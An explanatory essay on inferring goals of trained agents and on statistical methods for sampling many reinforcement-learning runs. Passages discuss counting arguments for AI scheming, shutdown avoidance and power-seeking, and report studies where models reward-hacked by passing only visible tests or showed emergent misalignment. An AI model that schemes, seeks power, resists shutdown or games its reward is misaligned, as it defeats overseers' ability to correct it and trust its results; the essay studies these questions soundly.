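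A goal need not be explicit, but saying that a policy is optimal for some reward function means very little. This is true of every policy, because every action is optimal if the reward is 0 everywhere. A goal inferred from an agent's behaviour in some situations is useful only if researchers can use it to predict what the agent does in others. They can test this by training an agent, writing down what they would expect it to do under several candidate goals, and then changing the environment. The maze experiment is such a test, though only for one task. It is better evidence against a uniform draw than against goals in general, since a preference for both cheese and the top-right corner could be described as a goal.

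### Whether compatible goals are equally likely

The uniform draw makes the shutdown result a counting argument. Such arguments hold that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y (*Counting arguments in AI safety*, 2026). In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that this reasoning fails for neural networks. They mainly dispute the claim that training will tend to produce schemers, which are AI systems that behave well during training in order to pursue ulterior motives later. The argument for that claim is that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour.

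Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so vastly many functions fit all 992 examples. By a rough calculation, only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those functions also gets more than half of the other problems right. By a counting argument, the network should therefore fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

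An experiment cited by Belrose and Pope shows that networks can represent functions that generalise badly, so an inability to represent them can't explain why ordinary training avoids them. By explicitly rewarding failure on held-out examples, researchers produced networks with nearly perfect accuracy on the training data and roughly chance accuracy on new data. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, even though bad solutions lay close to the ones it found.

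This is strong evidence against giving every function equal weight. In the odds formula, r is the average factor by which training favours functions that generalise, and here it is large enough to outweigh a majority of 10^185,000,000 to 1. If r could be that large, we can't determine what an agent will do by counting goals.

Defenders of counting arguments replied that we should count configurations of a network's weights rather than functions. A simple function corresponds to more configurations than a complicated one, so counting configurations leads to the correct prediction that networks will generalise. This reasoning is close to the hypothesis that training samples functions in proportion to the share of weight space that produces them. The defenders maintain that goals the designers didn't intend still outweigh the intended ones under any reasonable weighting.

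A critic in the same discussion answered that the conclusion then depends entirely on the weighting. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, but one can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. Similarly, a long list of unintended goals shows little about training unless one knows how much weight each goal gets.

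Another reply is that scheming differs from overfitting. A network that adds numbers badly will usually make mistakes that training can correct, whereas a capable schemer would give the right answers during training whatever its goal was, so the training data would not favour one goal over another. This reply is reasonable for systems that understand their training and plan around it. It doesn't apply to simple game-playing agents, and it doesn't show how likely training is to produce a schemer.

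CoinRun provides some evidence about the weights. A commenter on Belrose and Pope noted that when the experimenters moved the coin to random positions in just a few percent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent didn't learn any of them. In the original experiment, however, the agent learned to run to the end of the level, which nobody intended. Both results suggest that training favours simple goals that closely match what earned rewards, which may or may not include the intended goal.

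Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against equal weighting in another way. He mainly criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, in which shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. He proposes replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can't leave it.

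Suppose an agent can settle in one shutdown state or any of nine states outside it, and that it picks the state with the highest reward. If every arrangement of distinct rewards is equally likely, it chooses shutdown 10% of the time. If 91 dream states replace the shutdown state, it enters Dreamland 91% of the time. But it seems right that a sensible agent would regard the dream states as much the same, in which case their rewards would not be independent and the arrangements would not be equally likely. The number of states in a model therefore cannot by itself determine how likely shutdown is, and it doesn't follow that designers can make agents safe simply by offering them Dreamland.

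Thorstad also argues that the number of bad options is weak evidence of how close an agent came to choosing one. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Adding these crimes to the list of options increases the number of rearranged values that favour a crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to have become a criminal. Likewise, Thorstad expects a capable agent with reasonable training to learn that shutting down is better than doing serious harm to humanity.

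That expectation also needs evidence. Thorstad reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. This shows that the model can recognise the problem in a conversation, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do when pursuing a goal in an unfamiliar environment.

Experimenters could test the weighting for a particular pipeline by training many agents, putting each one in the same new situation, and recording how many shut down. The proportion would reflect the real weights without anyone having to identify or count the goals. It would apply only to that pipeline and situation, so it would not establish what much more capable agents would do.

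### From keeping options open to seeking power

An agent that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily seek power over people. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. A stronger claim is that agents will pursue power enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorem he examines doesn't establish this, and that resistance to shutdown matters mainly if an agent already has a dangerous goal.

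This objection disputes only the premise linking shutdown avoidance to catastrophe, not the mathematics. Part of the objection is conceptual, because an agent can keep its options open without taking control of anything. Experiments could still show what harm a trained agent will do to others to gain resources or avoid shutdown.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a more favourable account of the link between goals and power. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function that assigns a value to each final outcome. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws this function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. In his model, one situation gives the agent more power than another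 if it allows a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

If one choice offers everything that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to take it. The advantage can be small, because the extra options may be useless for most goals. If the larger choice expands the smaller one in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1. An agent may also accept some risk to reach such a position. Survival often fits this pattern, since an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing.

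Many choices can't be compared in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest prefers to rule that outcome out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it 3/12 instead of 1/9. Both agents' utilities could come from distributions that treat all outcomes alike, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which choice is more likely.

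In orbit terms, every arrangement of the first agent's utilities favours one choice, and every arrangement of the second agent's favours the other. An analyst who gives equal weight to the arrangements within each orbit therefore still needs to know which orbit the agent's goals are likely to come from to predict its choice. Tarsney concludes that ignorance about an agent's goals sometimes makes its behaviour impossible to predict, even if the agent is perfectly rational.

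The prediction is strongest when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive for nearly any goal, unless the agent's prospects without it were already very good or seeking it required sacrificing too much. In a world where many people and AI systems hold power, seeking more is usually risky and closes off other options, so Tarsney expects the theory to be less useful for predicting what agents will do. Testing trained agents could show which outcomes they prefer, but whether any of them will have an opportunity to gain near-absolute power also depends on their abilities and on what others can do to stop them.

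## Sampling training runs and reading the results

Experimenters can measure how common a behaviour is by training many policies with the same pipeline and recording what each one does. This requires no assumptions about how training weighs different goals. The statistics are mostly standard, but the data have two levels of randomness, one from the training run that produces each policy and one from the episodes that the policy plays.

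### The procedure

1. Fix the pipeline, and list the sources of randomness that will vary between runs.
2. Choose the behaviour to measure before training starts, with a rule that turns each episode into a number. "Walks well" is too vague, but "stays upright for all 1,000 steps" will do. Decide how to count runs that crash.
3. Train N policies from scratch, each with new seeds, and keep all of them.
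4. Freeze the weights and run each policy for M episodes under the same conditions.
5. Save the results of each policy separately before computing any averages.

Deciding which behaviours to test, how many policies to train and which runs to report before seeing the results helps avoid false positives. An analyst who compares two identical pipelines on 20 independent behaviours, testing each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Training extra policies until the result looks good or keeping only the best run causes a similar problem.

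Runs that share part of their training are not independent draws from the pipeline. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset instead of collecting its own experience. They trained 64 configurations of each algorithm in four phases, with five seeds per configuration. At the start of each phase after the first, every run restarted from the same saved network. From then on, the seeds of a configuration affected only which data the algorithm drew and which goals it attached to them. This design suits their purpose of comparing hyperparameters from a common starting point, but the five final policies could be very similar even though five complete runs might not be.

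### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

Write the score of policy i in episode j as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the mean score of the pipeline, aᵢ is the difference between policy i's own mean and μ, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of one episode. Let σ²(run) be the variance of a and σ²(episode) the variance of e. Averaging M episodes of one policy divides the episode variance by M but does not change aᵢ, so the average has variance σ²(run) + σ²(episode)/M. Averaging over N independent policies divides both terms by N:

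variance of the mean = σ²(run)/N + σ²(episode)/(NM)

Extra episodes shrink only the second term. However large M is, the variance stays above σ²(run)/N.

In an earlier example, half the runs yielded a policy that succeeds in 90% of episodes and the other half one that succeeds in 10%. There σ²(run) is 0.16 and σ²(episode) is 0.09, which gives these standard errors for the mean success rate:

| Policies | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error |
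|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.040 |

One episode from each of 100 policies gives a better estimate than 1,000 episodes from each of ten. Training usually costs far more than testing, though, so a single episode per policy would be wasteful. If a training run costs c times as much as an episode, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

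M = √(c · σ²(episode)/σ²(run))

With c = 10,000, this comes to 75 episodes per policy in the example.

A common mistake is to treat all NM episodes as independent. With ten policies and 1,000 episodes each, that would give a standard error of 0.005, about 25 times too small. The simplest remedy is to average each policy's scores and calculate the standard error from those N averages, which already reflect both kinds of chance. Subtracting the average within-policy variance, divided by M, from the variance of the N averages gives an estimate of σ²(run).

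Claims about individual policies may need many more episodes. A policy that falls over in 1% of its episodes has a 90% chance of getting through ten without a fall, and it takes 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Giving every policy the same M starting states makes the policies easier to compare. But if those states are unusually easy, every average will be too high, and training more policies will not correct this.

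In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten policies with each of three algorithms on each of five Atari games, then recorded the final scores of 100 episodes per policy. In one case, all ten policies had similar score distributions, so most of the variation was between episodes. In Space Invaders, the distribution had two peaks only when the researchers combined the scores from all the policies. In Q*bert, individual policies trained with the A2C algorithm had two-peaked distributions, and the mean score of 2,425 was among the least common.

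The combined scores have two peaks in both games, but the risk of using a single trained policy differs. A Space Invaders policy may be weak overall, while a Q*bert policy plays some games well and others badly.

Clary and colleagues point out that running a trained policy for more episodes takes much less computation than training another, and recommend reporting score distributions for a few seeds. These distributions describe the sampled policies well but give little information about what another training run would produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested three trained agents per algorithm, with 30 evaluations each, on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Performance dropped on most of the altered versions, although they were meant to be simpler. Because this happened across many games, the overall conclusion depends less on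 the luck of three runs. The evidence for a single game would be weak, because even if all three agents failed on it, the 95% lower bound on the probability that another would fail is only 37%.

### A hundred runs on each task

Tanaka and Mahmood, whose pendulum experiment produced the 30% failure rate mentioned at the start, studied 59 simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained 100 policies with PPO and 100 with SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. Within each set of 100 runs, only the seed changed.

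Their score for a run is the average return over all training episodes, including the early ones, before the agent has learned much. This is a sensible measure for an agent that learns while in use. For a policy that will be frozen before deployment, the final behaviour matters more, and some of their comparisons also give results for the last 100,000 steps. The agent is still learning during those steps, so the results don't quite test the finished policy.

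The score distributions were often skewed or had two peaks. About 32% of the sets of 100 runs passed a Shapiro–Wilk test for normality at the 5% level. If all the distributions had been normal, about 95% would have passed.

On the pendulum task, one of the two peaks was near zero and contained the PPO runs that failed, roughly 30% of the total. This peak lay outside the range of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, so a reader who saw only that range would not know that any runs had failed.

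The same thing happens whenever runs form two tight clusters. Suppose a share p of runs scores 0 and the rest score d. The mean is (1 − p)d and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). The failures lie more than one standard deviation below the mean if

1 − p > √(p(1 − p))

which is true for every p below one half. Even a range of two standard deviations leaves them out if p is below 20%. If 30% of runs scored 0 and the rest scored 800, for example, the mean would be 560 and the standard deviation 367, so the usual range would start at 193.

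#### The percentile range

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, as a percentage of the possible range on the task:

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum − minimum)

For the example scores of 0 and 800, on a task with a scale of 0 to 1,000, this gives 80%. Forty-eight of the tasks have that scale. For the other 11, the researchers used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments, so those percentages would change if a later algorithm scored higher.

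The percentile range requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does not show how many runs fail. In the example, the range would be 80% whether a tenth or half of the runs scored 0, but zero if only 4% did.

On the 48 tasks scored from 0 to 1,000, Tanaka and Mahmood also ran TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2. These algorithms learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. The table gives averages over tasks, as percentages of the possible range:

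| Algorithm | Training steps | Median run | 5th percentile run | Percentile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 20.6 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 33.7 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 18.2 |

TD-MPC varied least and learned from far fewer steps than PPO. However, the last column covers only 21 of the 48 tasks. The researchers left out the 27 on which the 95th percentile run of at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000, because runs that all fail have similar scores and would make an algorithm look consistent. TD-MPC's own 95th percentile run scored below 200 on 17 tasks. When only an algorithm's own failed tasks are left out, TD-MPC's range is 13.4%, still the smallest of the four.

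For comparison, the researchers ran supervised image-recognition experiments, also 100 times each, and found a percentile range of at most 5%. They treat this as a reasonable target for reinforcement learning. The comparison fits the idea that feedback between a policy and its data is a major cause of run-to-run variation, but the tasks, networks and scores also differ.

One algorithm can perform much better than another but vary about as much between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, on five Atari games. Rainbow's 5th percentile run averaged 48.8% of the possible range, well above the 28.4% of DQN's 95th percentile run. Yet the percentile ranges were similar, at 14.3% for Rainbow and 17.4% for DQN.

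A percentile range can also shrink because every run has become equally bad. The researchers therefore compared medians as well when they tested whether normalising the signals inside the networks made training more consistent. Normalisation generally reduced variation or improved performance with PPO. With SAC, variation mostly stayed the same or increased.

The average learning curve can also mislead when some runs succeed and others fail, because it can level off at a value where no single run does. Tanaka and Mahmood instead plot every run and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

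#### How many runs it takes

Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that 90% is a compromise without much theory behind it, and that their method needs many runs. Even with 100 runs, the estimate of the 5th percentile depends on a few results, and a 95% confidence interval for it extends from the second-lowest to the eleventh-lowest run. With five runs, there is a 77% chance that all score above the true 5th percentile.

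The researchers argue that percentiles are still better than a standard deviation for describing five runs. That is reasonable for describing those particular runs, but the percentile range of five runs will usually underestimate the variation in the pipeline. The method is also hard to apply where a single run is very expensive, as with large language models.

### What small samples have hidden

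Most published experiments use far fewer than 100 runs. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained ten policies with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to make a simulated two-legged robot run, varying only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

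This result shows that five runs can mislead, but its p-value may be too low. All ten runs came from the same pipeline, so a valid test on a random split would give a p-value that low only about once in 600 tries. Either the split was very unusual or the test overstated the evidence. The test plausibly overstated it, because it covered the whole course of training and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent.

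Henderson and colleagues also calculated bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. On the same running task, PPO had a mean return of 3,043 with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165. Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because with only five runs a simple bootstrap interval is roughly two thirds as wide as the standard t-interval.

Henderson and colleagues suggested using power analysis to calculate how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size, but did not recommend a specific number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 17 runs per pipeline. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64. These figures assume that scores are roughly normal, which was often not the case on the 59 control tasks.

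To compare algorithms across many tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, with a bootstrap interval. It is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than the ordinary mean, which makes it useful for ranking algorithms but a poor measure of risk. If 20 of 100 runs on a single task score 0 and the other 80 score 800, the interquartile mean is 800, the same as if no run had failed.

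They also proposed performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each possible threshold and so keep the information about failures. Tanaka and Mahmood object that profiles need one curve for every combination of algorithm and task, or 118 curves for PPO and SAC on their 59 tasks. This practical objection matters less to an analyst interested in one pipeline on one task.

These recommendations have had limited effect in some fields. *SoK*, the cybersecurity review, examined 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Two reviewers assessed each paper. They found that 38 papers did not discuss multiple runs or variance, 6 did so partly, and 22 did so properly. The review recommends at least 5 runs, and preferably 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

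The review's own experiments show that 20 runs may be too few to detect a modest difference. In one experiment, an agent learned to find security flaws in web pages. It found 75.2% of them with the original description of the environment (95% interval 59.4% to 90.9%) and 85.3% with a more detailed one (76.7% to 94.0%). These intervals imply that the difference could be anywhere from about −8 to +28 percentage points, although *SoK* calls the improvement significant. They also imply a standard deviation across runs of about 35 points for the original version and 19 for the new one. Part of the gain may therefore be greater consistency between runs, which the scores of the 20 individual runs would show more clearly than the intervals.

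### Matching the statistic to the claim

A confidence interval for the mean supports a claim about the average over many runs, but not about a single new run. Other claims need other statistics, and the precision depends heavily on the number of runs:

| Claim | Statistic | With 10 runs | With 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over many runs | 95% interval for the mean | ±0.72 standard deviations | ±0.20 standard deviations |
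| The spread of typical runs | 5th to 95th percentile | 5th percentile is below the lowest run 60% of the time | 5th percentile is between the 2nd- and 11th-lowest runs |
| Where at least 90% of future runs will fall | Tolerance interval | Lowest to highest run, with only 26% confidence | 3rd-lowest to 2nd-highest run, with over 95% confidence |
| The share of runs below any threshold | Whole distribution function | ±0.43 | ±0.136 |
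| The share that fails, if 30% of the sample did | 95% interval for a proportion | 7% to 65% | 21% to 40% |

The interval for the mean assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, but the others make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tolerance and percentile results apply to continuous scores and remain valid, though conservative, when scores are tied.

A tolerance interval contains at least a stated share of the distribution with a stated confidence. Patterson and colleagues recommend it for reporting performance variation. The simplest version runs from the lowest to the highest result, and contains at least a share β of all future runs with confidence

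1 − Nβ^(N−1) + (N − 1)β^N

For β = 0.9, this first exceeds 95% at 46 runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals more complicated than necessary for measuring variation. With 100 runs, the two methods give similar answers, so their simpler percentile range is easier to justify. With ten runs, the sample provides little information about the extremes, and the tolerance calculation shows this while the percentile range hides it.

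The distribution function gives, for every score x, the share of runs that score x or less. The analyst estimates it by counting, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides a band around the estimate:

ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2N))

With probability at least 1 − α, the true function lies within ε of the estimated one at every score simultaneously. For α = 0.05 and N = 100, ε is 0.136.

Because the band covers all scores at once, the analyst may choose a threshold after seeing the data. If 30 of 100 runs fall below that threshold, the true share is between about 16% and 44%. If the analyst had fixed the threshold before training, the interval would have been 21% to 40%. Narrowing the band to ±0.05 would take 738 runs, so choosing the threshold in advance usually takes fewer runs.

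### When no run fails

Suppose that none of N policies fails. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
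| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The cybersecurity review's minimum of five runs may be enough for a rough average, but a pipeline that fails almost half the time could still succeed in all five. When all N runs in a larger sample succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/N.

The bound depends on how the analyst defines failure. If a policy fails when it crashes in any of 100 test episodes, the bound applies to the probability that a new policy would crash in such a test. Some policies that pass may still crash occasionally, and pooling the episodes does not solve this. Ten policies with 100 clean episodes each provide 1,000 in total, and the formula would give an upper bound of 0.3% if these were independent. But if 20% of the pipeline's policies crash in every episode, a sample of ten still has an 11% chance of containing none of them.

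### Equal returns and different behaviour

A failure rule based on return can miss important differences between policies, because the return reduces a whole trajectory to one number. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, the algorithm DDPG learned to survive until the 1,000-step time limit and collect a return of about 1,000 from the survival bonus alone. A policy that hopped forward quickly and then fell over could get a similar return.

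Similar differences can arise between runs of one pipeline. In a maze with two equally short routes to the exit, half the runs might learn to go left and the other half right. All the policies would earn the same return, so its standard deviation and percentile range would be zero. If somebody later blocks the left route, the policies that go left may fail. To predict this, the analyst has to record which route each policy takes.

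Flageat and colleagues study a related problem, which they call behavioural reproducibility, within a single policy. Their example is a kitchen robot that always gathers the right ingredients but takes a different path each time, so the people around it can't anticipate where it will go. To measure this variation, they summarise each episode with a few numbers, which for a walking robot are the average times each foot spends on the ground. An alternative is to compare the distributions of states the robot visits.

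They run the policy 256 times, calculate the distance between every pair of episodes, and report the median absolute deviation of these distances, which is the median of |distance − median distance|. This measure depends on how much the distances vary, not on how large they are. If every pair of episodes were exactly 10 units apart, it would be zero, just as if all the episodes were identical. Reporting the median distance as well would distinguish these two cases.

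On a simulated four-legged robot, a training method that explicitly favoured consistent returns also produced consistent footfall patterns. However, similar methods had a weaker advantage on other tasks. Consistent returns are therefore only partial evidence of consistent behaviour, even for one policy.

The same distances can show how much behaviour varies between training runs. The analyst compares pairs of episodes from the same policy with pairs from different policies. If the distances are similar, the training run made little difference to the behaviour measured. In the maze, with the left route coded as 0 and the right as 1, the distance within a policy is always 0, while the distance between two randomly chosen policies is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ten policies provide 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so the sample size is still ten.

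Another way to compare policies is to test whether recordings of their play can identify them. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) runs this test on seven Atari games with 20 agents, trained using four algorithms with five seeds each. It assumes that each agent has its own style of play and tests whether a measure of style can match recordings to the right agent. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time, and a measure that could identify only the algorithm would succeed 20% of the time. Evidence that training runs differ therefore requires distinguishing between agents that share an algorithm.

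## Drawing conclusions when training can be run only once or a few times

Training a policy a hundred times is practical for a simulated pendulum but rarely for a large language model. Such a model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then usually learns to imitate good answers, and often finishes with reinforcement learning, in which its actions are the words it writes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives a figure of about 49 GPU-hours for one reinforcement learning run on a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A hundred runs would take about 4,900 GPU-hours, even without repeating the pretraining. Analysts of larger models therefore often have only a few runs, or one, and look for substitutes that need less computation.

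### What repeated runs have found

Much of the evidence comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates several answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average.

Test scores sometimes vary little between training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per condition. The share of problems solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. *LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a component that writes prompts for a fixed language model. Three runs on different draws of the training data scored 0.534, 0.528 and 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeating one run with the same seed changed the score by only 0.001.

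However, three runs are weak evidence about the spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value, so an observed standard deviation of 0.5 points is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.1 points.

Measures of behaviour can vary much more than test scores. In *Why2Speak*, the model Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether to speak or stay silent. *Why2Speak* tests whether the content of the reasoning matters by cutting it off halfway, or replacing it with neutral filler of the same length, and counting how many decisions change. Before reinforcement learning, cutting changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is called the dependence gap. A positive gap means that keeping half of the real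 reasoning preserves more decisions than filler does.

The researchers then trained three policies with a reward for correct decisions, and three with an added bonus when completing the reasoning changed the decision:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

All six gaps, including the negative one, differ significantly from zero when the test treats conversations as the sample, but those tests apply only to the individual policies. For the accuracy reward itself, the sample is three training runs, and the 95% interval for the mean gap is −0.20 to +0.26. Someone who trained only one policy per reward could have found the bonus ahead by 0.18 or behind by 0.05.

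Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, can also appear in some runs and not others. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model ten times on programming problems. The reward depended on passing one test shown in the prompt, and the other tests were hidden. Seven runs learned to pass the visible test on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on under 2%. Two collapsed and passed nothing. The tenth run passed the visible test on only 8% of problems and fully solved none, although the paper's rule labelled it "honest".

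The 95% interval for the share of runs that end in hacking is wide, from 35% to 93%. But the experiment does show that one run would have been a poor guide, since three of the ten ended differently from the rest.

The onset of hacking also varies between runs. Deng and colleagues gave models programming problems with a loophole that let them supply their own tests. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the answers exploited the loophole. For each of eight training recipes, they trained a 4-billion-weight model ten times, split the runs into two groups of five, and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error over many random splits was 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%. Five runs therefore gave only a rough estimate of the typical onset.

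In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) corrected specific mistakes in a 35-billion-weight agent that operates websites. On a job site, the agent had to learn to click a filter for remote work. Their method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a more capable model. Five runs produced the right click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test situations. Teaching the agent to stop after completing an order was more reliable, succeeding in a mean of 97% of test situations with a standard deviation of 6 points.

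Sahu and Pandey withdrew two of their earlier conclusions after training with more seeds. One was that training could not fix the filter mistake, which someone might have concluded from the run at 0% alone. They work for AI companies and have not released the environments or the training system, so others cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

For misaligned behaviour, the closest evidence comes from supervised training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The study trained 12 open models with two seeds each. The effect was significant with both seeds for two models, and with only one seed for three. Two similar effects can fall on either side of a significance threshold, so a split result doesn't prove that the seeds behaved differently.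 For one 70-billion-weight model, though, the estimated effect was twice as large with one seed as with the other.

### What each substitute samples

When repeating all of training is too expensive, analysts repeat part of it or study something related. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state from which training can resume.

| Substitute | Distribution that the results come from | What is missing |
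|---|---|---|
| Several branches from one checkpoint | Final policies, given that checkpoint | Variation that arose before the checkpoint |
| Retraining only the last stage | Final policies, given the model that entered that stage | Variation from pretraining and other earlier stages |
| Successive checkpoints of one run | One policy from each of several stopping times, all with a shared history | Independent runs |
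| Full runs of a smaller model | Policies from a different pipeline | Any effect of model size |

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

To branch a run, the analyst loads a checkpoint several times and continues each copy with new seeds. Let B be the checkpoint and Y the score of the final policy. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | B)] + Var(E[Y | B])

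The first term is the variance in results among branches of the same checkpoint, averaged over all checkpoints the pipeline might have reached. The second is the variance between those checkpoints' average results. Branches from one checkpoint give no information about the second term.

In an invented example, final scores have a variance of 100, half of it from before the branch. Full runs then have a standard deviation of 10 points, while the variance among branches from the same checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints, is 50, for a standard deviation of about 7. If the branch variance is 90 for half the checkpoints and 10 for the rest, the average is still 50, but an experiment that branches from only one checkpoint would be estimating either 90 or 10.

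The error in the mean is more serious. With ten branches, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(50/10), or 2.2 points. But the average of those branches has a variance of 50 + 50/10 = 55 as an estimate of the pipeline's mean, so the correct standard error is 7.4. A thousand branches would only reduce it to 7.1, while ten full runs would reduce it to 3.2.

Branching from several independent checkpoints measures both variance terms. This is the earlier two-level design, with checkpoints in place of policies and branches in place of episodes. If the two variances are equal and reaching a checkpoint takes nine times as much compute as one branch, three branches per checkpoint give the lowest variance for a given compute budget.

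Holding the training data fixed hides variance, just as holding a checkpoint fixed does. Sahu and Pandey trained with every combination of several data samples and seeds. On the hardest of three corrections, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance, which repeated runs on one dataset would have missed. The seed accounted for at most 10% on any of the three. Most of the rest came from differences between runs with the same data and seed, so recording seeds would not have made these results repeatable.

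Sometimes the analyst wants the branched distribution. If a developer has already chosen a checkpoint and will train several products from it, variation before that checkpoint no longer matters.

### Retraining only the last stage

Most experiments on language-model reinforcement learning are branched, meaning that their runs start from the same model, though they aren't described that way. All six trained policies in *Why2Speak* began from the same instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. The spread among them reflects how much further GRPO runs from that model would vary, but excludes any variation from repeating the model's pretraining and instruction tuning.

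The last stage of training can produce a large spread in results by itself. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeated supervised fine-tuning with five seeds on a range of language tasks. The variance in accuracy ranged from 0.07 on one task to 18.22 on another, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points. The spread measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the spread on another.

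Less is known about how much the earlier stages contribute. *Straight to Zero* (2025) pretrained a model with 111 million weights five times per configuration and found very little variation in its prediction error on new text, except with a constant, high learning rate. But models that predict text equally well may still respond differently to later training. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains language models to imitate students, repeated both of its training stages with three seeds. One of its chess scores was 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.0009. So repeating an additional stage doesn't always widen the spread much, although an average over 30 simulated players could hide changes in individual ones.

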